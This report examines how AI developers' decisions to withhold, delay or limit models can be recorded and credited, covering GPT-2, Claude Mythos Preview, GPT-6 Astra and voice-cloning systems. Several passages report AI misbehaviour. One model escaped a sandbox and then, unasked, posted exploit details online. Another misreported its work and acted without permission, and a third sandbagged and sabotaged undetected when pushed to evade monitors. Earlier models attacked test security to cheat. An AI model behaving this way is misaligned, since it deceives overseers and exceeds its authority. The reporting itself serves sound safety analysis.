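# Decisions not to build or release AI systems, and how they can be recorded, checked and credited

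## What it means to hold an AI system back

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes decide, for safety reasons, not to build, finish or publicly release a system. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Earlier cases include GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release earlier in 2026.

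A decision to hold back is any decision, made at least partly for safety, not to build, train further, release or fully release an AI system or one of its capabilities. Examples range from never starting a training run to selling a model with one feature switched off. Labs that make these decisions give up different things, and an outsider would have to look in different places to find out about them.

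### The life of a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers collect and clean data, then run pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so starting is itself a major decision.

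Later training turns the result into something people can use. Reinforcement learning, a common method, rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing. Some tests measure dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In others, a "red team" of evaluators searches for ways to make the model misbehave. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, and a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Anyone deciding whether to stop at this point therefore has incomplete evidence.

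A model's first users are often the developer's own staff. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it too. Some writers reserve the term for models that only the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that narrower definition because it leaves out models that customers use but that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or running safety research. A company can also use a model for its whole working life without ever offering it to the public, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

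A developer can release a model in several ways, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges from fully closed to fully open. Limited access means release only to chosen users or organisations. General release usually means that anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. In both cases the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

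Publishing the weights ends that control. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data and code that would make it fully open source. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot reverse the release. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it and can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

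A developer can stop at any point along this path before the weights are public, and the consequences depend on where it stops. If it stops before pretraining, there is no model to steal or misuse. If it stops after pretraining, the weights exist and it has to guard them. If it stops after internal deployment has begun, it may already depend on the model for its research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

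### Five kinds of decision

1. Not building. The developer could train a system and decides against it. In November 2026 Mills reported, from sources inside and outside OpenAI and Anthropic, a debate over whether to train new models at all.
2. Halting training. The developer stops a training run, or a programme of runs, for good or for a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, which it used to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.
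3. Not releasing. The model exists and works, and the developer keeps it from outside users altogether. GPT-6.1 Astra belongs here.
4. Delaying or limiting release. The developer releases the model later than it could have, to fewer people, or in a weaker version. Staged release combines these: the model goes out in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, with time between steps to look for harm.
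5. Leaving out or disabling a capability. The release goes ahead without something the model could have done. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model afterwards to suppress what it has learned (researchers call this "unlearning", and current methods are not robust), or switch off a feature.

A delay with no end date is hard to tell from a refusal to release. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August 2026, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Whether this was a delay in training or left something unbuilt depends on whether the run later went ahead. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills about delays at an earlier stage, in the pretraining of a recent model, to allow for more security. A sound description of any such decision therefore includes a date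 and the action the developer held back from.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Many developers have written down in advance when they would stop. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. A framework usually consists of if-then commitments, in which the company says it will take a certain step if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

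OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may still deploy such a model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route to such harm, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These labels mean different things at different companies. In the version of Meta's framework that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, "high" risk means that the model is not released, and "critical" means that development stops.

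People still have to apply the rules. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Frameworks now also have a legal role, and OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures bring that risk down.

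A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Developers normally publish one when they release a model, so a shelved model may never have one. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to publishing test results and its reasoning "for major deployments". Because a shelved model is not deployed, this commitment would not require OpenAI to tell the public what it found, though it keeps an internal record of the advisory group's decisions and reasons in any case.

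### When a safety decision changes something

Some decisions to hold back an AI system change what happens, while others only put a safety label on what would have happened anyway. A decision has additionality, meaning that it made a difference, if the developer could have gone ahead, would have done so without the safety concern, and did not. The second condition is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances, and it is nearly always the hardest to establish.

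The first of three invented labs, Harbour, has finished a coding model, set a launch date in June and signed forty customers. In May its testers find that the model can guide a novice through breaking into a hospital network, and Harbour shelves it. Harbour could have launched the model and would have done so without the testers' finding, so its decision changed the outcome.

Quarry has also finished a model, and its testers find the same flaw. But each answer costs Quarry more to produce than any customer would pay, and the finance department has already ruled out a launch. Quarry announces that it has shelved the model for safety. Its managers may be sincere about the danger, but the decision still fails the test because Quarry would not have released the model even without the flaw. If the cost of running the model falls by nine tenths a year later, customers appear, and Quarry again declines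 to sell because of the flaw, the renewed decision passes because the safety concern is now what prevents the release.

Attic is a ten-person company with no prospect of buying the chips for a large training run. It publishes a pledge never to build a model as strong as Harbour's. This does not count as a decision not to build, because Attic could not have built the model. The pledge might still influence other companies or lawmakers, and that effect would be worth studying.

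A partial measure, such as a delay or a cap on users, holds a system back only to the extent that the lab would otherwise have released it sooner or more widely. A lab that planned to launch in October but launches in January because of a safety problem has held the system back for three months. A lab that admits only a thousand users may have servers for only a thousand, in which case its safety concern has not yet limited the release.

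GPT-6.1 Astra provides an example of evidence for the middle condition. Zeff reported that OpenAI had been aiming to launch the model in October, inside ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. A launch planned for only weeks away is good evidence that release was coming, but not proof, because companies also cancel launches for ordinary reasons.

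### Four questions to keep apart

A decision to hold back an AI system raises four separate questions: whether outsiders know of it, whether they can check it, whether safety was the reason for it, and whether it reduced harm. In public debate, people tend to confuse these questions and treat a doubt about one as a judgment on all four.

At the closed end of Solaiman's range, only a select group within the developer knows that a system exists, even after it is fully trained. A decision not to release such a system could be sincere and useful, yet unknown to anyone outside that group. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, now requires them to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal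 deployments.

Outsiders may know about a decision to hold a system back without being able to check it. OpenAI announced that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but the announcement contains no training logs or outside confirmation that would let a reader verify the dates or see which runs stopped. That is no reason to think the statement false, but readers who believe it are trusting the company.

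The reason for a decision is even harder to see, because the same flaw can make a system both unsafe and a worse product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These are safety failures, but paying customers would also complain about them, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back as well.

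The motive for holding a system back does not determine whether doing so prevents harm. If Harbour shelves its model for safety and a rival launches an equally capable one the next week, the hospitals are hardly safer. If Quarry's shelved model would have given criminals a harmful capability they could not get elsewhere, Quarry's accountants prevented harm without meaning to. Much depends on substitutes, which are other systems, from anyone, that give users much the same capability as the one held back.

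*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Each group of would-be users finds a substitute at some rate λ per year, by building one, stealing one or buying access to a competitor's. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rate is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain common software. After one year, the chance of still lacking a substitute is about 39 per cent for the attackers and about 50 per cent for the defenders. On those numbers, holding the AI system back deprives the defenders of the capability for longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

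The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release. Holding back may stop casual wrongdoers almost entirely, because they have few other ways to get the capability, and published weights cannot be recalled. Controlled access, early access for defenders and open release can each be the best option, depending on the numbers used. The existence of substitutes is also a weaker excuse for releasing when every developer uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can add up to a large risk, even if each adds an acceptably small one to what is already available.

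Any count of harm also has to include what happens inside the company. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A decision not to release would not have prevented the hack. OpenAI responded by pausing the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

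## Releases that were delayed, staged or limited

A decision to hold back a system leaves the most evidence when some outsiders can still use it, because the developer then normally publishes its tests and reasons. GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are well-documented examples. In each case, the developer announced the model before most people could use it.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes (124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters), and the larger versions tended to write more reliably.

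In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version. The next two sizes followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the company feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It also wanted to give researchers and the public time to adjust.

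In May, OpenAI published sample text from all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so that outsiders could build detectors for those too. Four research institutions studied the larger versions before their public release under a legal agreement. OpenAI's template for that agreement required partners to submit manuscripts for safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and it let OpenAI block publication only on safety grounds. Some of the evidence about GPT-2 therefore came from researchers who depended on OpenAI for access.

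OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the discussion. These people showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw nobody writing code to turn GPT-2 into a spam or phishing tool. This kind of monitoring can detect amateurs and moderately skilled programmers who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it can easily miss a state-backed group, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

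OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version and 74 per cent for the largest, where guessing would score 50. A stronger detector, made by retraining another language model, RoBERTa, reached about 95 per cent on the largest version. It did worse on short texts, and its accuracy passed 90 per cent only when they reached around 70 English words. If one post in a hundred on a website came from GPT-2, even a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of text would wrongly flag about five genuine posts for every synthetic one it caught.

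Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for genuine articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, credibility differed less between the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. On this measure, OpenAI had already released most of the model's ability to produce credible stories by August, and the last three months of delay withheld relatively little.

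By then, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had little warning of such efforts, because labs usually keep unpublished work private.

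Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence also staged the release of Grover, a model that could write fake news, and gave other researchers early access. The largest version detected text from Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy, and its developers argued that releasing such generators helps defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. Its RoBERTa detector outperformed one of equal capacity built from GPT-2, which suggests that defenders do not always need the generator itself, although they do need samples of its output.

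OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after finding what Solaiman and colleagues called "minimal evidence of planned misuse". They concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skills. They also wrote that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy once it had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because a motivated group could reproduce the rest. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger thezvi called GPT-2 harmless but thought the original concern was reasonable, since OpenAI did not know what effect easily generated text would have.

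### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posed a more concrete danger because it could find security flaws in software and turn them into exploits, or working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

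The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 built working exploits from them only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the test ran on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, and that almost every successful run used the same two bugs. Outside testers found that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but that it failed a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

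Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Its staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access for defensive security work. A model of the same class became publicly available nine weeks after the announcement, but Mythos Preview itself stayed limited to approved users.

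The stated purpose of the restriction was to let defenders secure important software before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits and chain them into complete attacks as one of the main reasons for it. Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, and its overall assessment under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore chose to go beyond its published rules, so outsiders could not use those rules to predict when the restriction would end.

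The system card was Anthropic's first for a model not on general sale, and it included unflattering details. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites. Anthropic disclosed less about the flaws in other people's software, because more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched. Instead, it published hash commitments, short codes that let readers check later that nobody has altered a secret document. Until the documents are released, readers cannot tell from the codes whether a flaw is real or serious.

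By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, the company added about 150 organisations to the project. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and as far as it knew, nobody had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

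One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave approved defenders the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. When someone asks Fable 5 for help in a high-risk area such as hacking or biology, the system usually passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

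The two June statements are hard to reconcile. On 2 June, Anthropic may have been describing safeguards strong and precise enough to separate defensive from offensive work. Fable 5's safeguards are less precise. They reroute whole categories of request, and Penn admitted that they would block some harmless ones. If so, Anthropic ended the delay by leaving most of the dangerous capability out of the public product.

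Access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives their system card. A suspension like this does not count as a developer's decision to hold back. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both, and in October it merged Glasswing with another access scheme for security professionals to form three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

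### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra was given the source code of widely used software, standard research tools and a goal, while experts supervised without offering hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a web browser, but that copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system. It got a perfect score on a public exploit-building benchmark, but OpenAI cautioned that the score might be inflated because Astra had in at least one case recalled a known flaw from its training.

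An outside security firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, so the company's decision to place Astra above it is based largely on its own expert-led tests.

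On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The next day, it announced that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It gave no earlier launch date in these statements, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those days were due to the delay. The company separately paused some training after the Hugging Face hack, and restarted the largest affected run on 28 August.

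OpenAI was applying the rules for Critical models in its *Preparedness Framework*. The dangers it named were that criminals would use Astra and that Astra would take harmful, unauthorised actions. The second danger can arise inside the company, so postponing the public launch would not have been enough.

The system card appeared on the day of release. OpenAI later expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

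Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Later that month it cancelled the launch of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

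### What the time was used for

In 2019 OpenAI used the delay mainly to study GPT-2 and help others detect its output. Anthropic used the restriction on Mythos Preview to get other organisations' software repaired while it worked on safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI concentrated on its own model and systems. Evidence of benefit is easiest to examine for software repair, because it is clear whether a patch exists.

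Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla maintains Firefox and can ship its own fixes. Progress was much slower in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to such projects and 97 known patches, figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, nearly seven months after the project began, there were 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches, according to Anthropic (2026). The patched share was still only 12 per cent, up from 6 per cent in May.

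A stronger model could not remove this bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not document. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings in November and only 217 marked as fixed. This implies a success rate below 1 per cent, which is too severe. Most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer, and the count of 217 comes from a ledger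 that lists far fewer fixes than Anthropic's dashboard. Neither the ledger nor the dashboard includes every repair that partners made to their own products.

But VulnCheck's researcher also found problems that a better denominator would not solve. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) could not reconcile the 421 patched flaws shown on the dashboard in September with the 202 in the ledger. The severity ratings also looked weaker as more people checked them. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed only 62 per cent of them as such. In Garrity's sample, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers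 gave that rating to 51.3 per cent. The headline figure of 10,000 severe flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much danger Glasswing removed.

The Astra delay led OpenAI to encrypt copies of the model, isolate its test environments and extend automatic monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools. OpenAI also began requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The timing fits well, since OpenAI announced several of these steps on 7 August and said they were working by the launch. It has not published a measure of how much risk they removed.

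The figures OpenAI did publish concern Astra's behaviour. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but most of them probably did not come from the delay. OpenAI attributed Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed the data used in pretraining, and that work must have started well before August.

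OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and this safeguard had also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI wrote that it took this trend seriously and was still investigating it, though it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

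There is less evidence about the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic reported extensive attempts to break its filters before launch, and it told Nolan that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran without passing anything to the weaker model. That figure shows how rarely the filters interrupt customers, but not how often a determined attacker gets past them.

### The comparison that never happened

Knowing what a delay achieved would require comparing it with an immediate, unrestricted release of the same model. Nobody made such a release in any of these cases, and the available substitutes allow only rough comparisons.

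GPT-2 offers the best comparison for judging whether a delay prevented misuse, because students at Brown released a similar model in August 2019 while OpenAI was still withholding its full version. By November, OpenAI had seen no significant move towards misuse, which suggests that the final months of delay prevented little. This evidence is weak because three months is short and OpenAI was watching mainly public forums. The effect of the earlier months is even harder to judge, since there would be no visible abuse if the model was harmless, the delay worked or attackers hid their activity well.

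Some of the flaws found with Mythos Preview would have been fixed anyway. Garrity found 18 that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted that AISLE, a separate security group, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Glasswing deserves less credit for these individual fixes, but the overlap makes its purpose more urgent, because an attacker might also find a flaw that two groups of defenders can find independently.

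VulnCheck had identified real-world exploitation of only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it attributed to Anthropic. This may be because the restriction kept attackers from learning of the flaws in time, or because few of the flaws were worth attacking. The restriction may also have been imperfect. According to a headline on the technology site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. If that refers to Mythos Preview and the report is correct, at least one group outside the programme had the capability almost from the start.

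About 50 organisations had access through Glasswing from April, and another 150 from June. Researchers could still make a partial comparison of how many serious break-ins each group suffered in the months between. However, Anthropic did not choose the early partners at random, and the two groups probably faced different threats to begin with.

By one measure, the head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it forecast that rivals would need six to twelve months to match Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released Astra after three. Whether that ended the defenders' advantage depends on how well OpenAI's block on exploit creation works, because an attacker who can get around it no longer needs Anthropic's model.

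OpenAI tested one counterfactual for Astra and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. But those safeguards existed before the August delay, so the result doesn't show what the delay added. A more useful test would be to attack Astra twice, once with the protections in place on 6 August and once with those in place at launch. OpenAI's published comparisons were with GPT-5.6 Sol, which differs from Astra in far more than four weeks of safety work.

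## Voice cloning and biology: capabilities held back or left out

In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI announced software that could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and all three withheld the cloning function from the general public. Developers of biological models have more often removed dangerous material from the training data and then released the model. Outsiders can test these released models to check whether the knowledge is missing, but have no such access to the withheld voice models.

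### Four systems that copy voices

Microsoft published its research on VALL-E in January 2023, in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The system turns speech into a sequence of codes and learns to continue the sequence, much as a language model continues a sentence. The researchers trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech, where earlier systems had used at most 600. Given a three-second recording of a new speaker, VALL-E can read a text in that person's voice, and it can keep the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. In one listening test, people rated its speech about as natural as real recordings, but less similar to the speaker (3.81 on a five-point scale, against 4.29 for genuine speech).

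The researchers warned that people could use VALL-E to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system. The public got the paper and a set of audio samples, which the project's website, Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, labels as being for research demonstration only.

VALL-E 2 followed in June 2024. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed that it had reached "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than genuine recordings for accuracy, naturalness and resemblance to the speaker on two standard test sets. Its demonstrations also use samples as short as three seconds. The researchers called it "purely a research project" and wrote that they had no plans to put it into a product or give the public access. That statement is still on Microsoft's website in 2026.

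Microsoft's reason for keeping VALL-E 2 private is less clear than press coverage suggested. Microsoft lists impersonation among the risks and says that a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm the speaker's consent and a detector for synthetic speech. But it does not say, on the website or in the paper, that it kept the model private because of possible misuse. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the story under the heading "No release due to high risk of misuse". That may be right, but VALL-E 2 may also have been an ordinary research prototype that nobody at Microsoft had planned to sell, in which case the safety concern made no difference to whether it was released.

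Meta's Voicebox model, announced in June 2023, could clone a voice from only two seconds of sample audio and speak six languages. According to Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), the company withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published audio samples and a research paper instead.

Meta withheld the finished Voicebox model but published much of what other skilled teams would need to build one. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes the training method, the structure of the model and the amount of data. It also reports that software transcribing the model's speech got 1.9 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 5.9 per cent for VALL-E, and that the model ran up to 20 times faster.

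Meta also described how it built a classifier to distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. The classifier has little use as long as nobody outside Meta can run Voicebox, though it might help detect speech from a copy that someone built from the paper.

Meta's announcement has no update reporting a release. In November 2023 Meta (2023) introduced a successor, Audiobox, and invited researchers to apply for grants to study its safety. Meta opened an interactive demo that December and had withdrawn it by February 2026.

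OpenAI had already used Voice Engine in public products before it restricted access to the model's voice cloning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first developed the model in late 2022, used it for ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and offered developers six preset voices that November. A professional actor supplied a 15-second sample for each preset voice. The same process would work with anyone's sample, so OpenAI was using a cloning tool commercially but had chosen not to let customers clone voices themselves.

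In March 2024 OpenAI let a small group of partners make custom voices. The company explained in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would "preview but not widely release" the technology because of the potential for misuse, a particular worry in an election year. Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice just before the state's primary. OpenAI's partners had to obtain the speaker's consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial and prevent individual users from creating their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

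Of the four voice models, Voice Engine offers the best evidence that the developer could have released it, because it already worked in products with many users. The preview also gave some idea of the benefits that the restriction limited. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They needed only the audio from a video for a school project. Needing so little audio would also make the tool useful to an impostor, since many people have posted 15 seconds of speech somewhere.

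OpenAI said it wanted any broad release to include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. BGR reported that more than a year after the preview, only a short list of partners had access. In December 2025 OpenAI announced wider access to a product called Custom Voices, which *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) described as limited to eligible customers for safety reasons.

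The current rules include a version of the first safeguard. OpenAI requires a customer to upload two recordings, one of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent and one for the model to copy, and it rejects them if the voices do not match. Its instructions to developers do not mention a no-go list. OpenAI also lets any customer of its programming interface create a voice from a written description, without a recording, but tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person. In September 2026 it brought custom voices to GPT-Live-1, a model for spoken conversation (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). OpenAI does not name Voice Engine in its instructions or in the December announcement, so the current product may run on a different model, but the restriction on cloning has remained in place since the preview.

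### What other companies were selling

Commercial tools could already clone voices when Meta announced Voicebox. Gizmodo named ElevenLabs and Speechify as alternatives, but said they usually needed quite a bit more audio for a good result. By March 2024, when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, several startups were selling voice cloning, and Fortune reported that some of their products were open to the public. Larger companies have since joined them, including xAI, which now lets customers copy a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds.

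The public therefore got voice cloning even though Meta and OpenAI withheld their models. At most, the companies kept back a version that needed less audio or sounded better. Any protection this gave was greater for private people than for public figures. An impostor whose tool needs several minutes of audio can download hours of a president's speeches, but not enough audio of someone whose only public recording is a short video clip. Preventing fraud against ordinary families is thus a better argument for these decisions than preventing election interference, although OpenAI stressed the election.

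The first public tool that matched VALL-E or Voicebox is harder to date. Someone would have to run the public tool and the private model on the same speakers and texts, and outsiders have no access to the private models. Even competing laboratories have had to rely on one another's publications. Chen and colleagues' chart comparing VALL-E 2 with other systems uses scores from the original papers, and they acknowledge that it ignores differences in training data and design. They also caution that their claim of human parity rests only on the two test sets. Outsiders can only listen to the samples that Microsoft selected, so they cannot test the model on a difficult accent or a noisy phone recording.

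Keeping VALL-E 2 private may have prevented some convincing frauds if the model is as good as Microsoft reported. If it works well only on clean audiobook recordings, the company gave up little by withholding it.

Microsoft's decision to keep VALL-E 2 private did not extend to all its speech models. In August 2025, while VALL-E 2 was still private, the company published the code of VibeVoice-TTS, which could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. It removed the text-to-speech code 11 days later because, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". *VibeVoice* does not describe those uses. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed the trained weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 2026.

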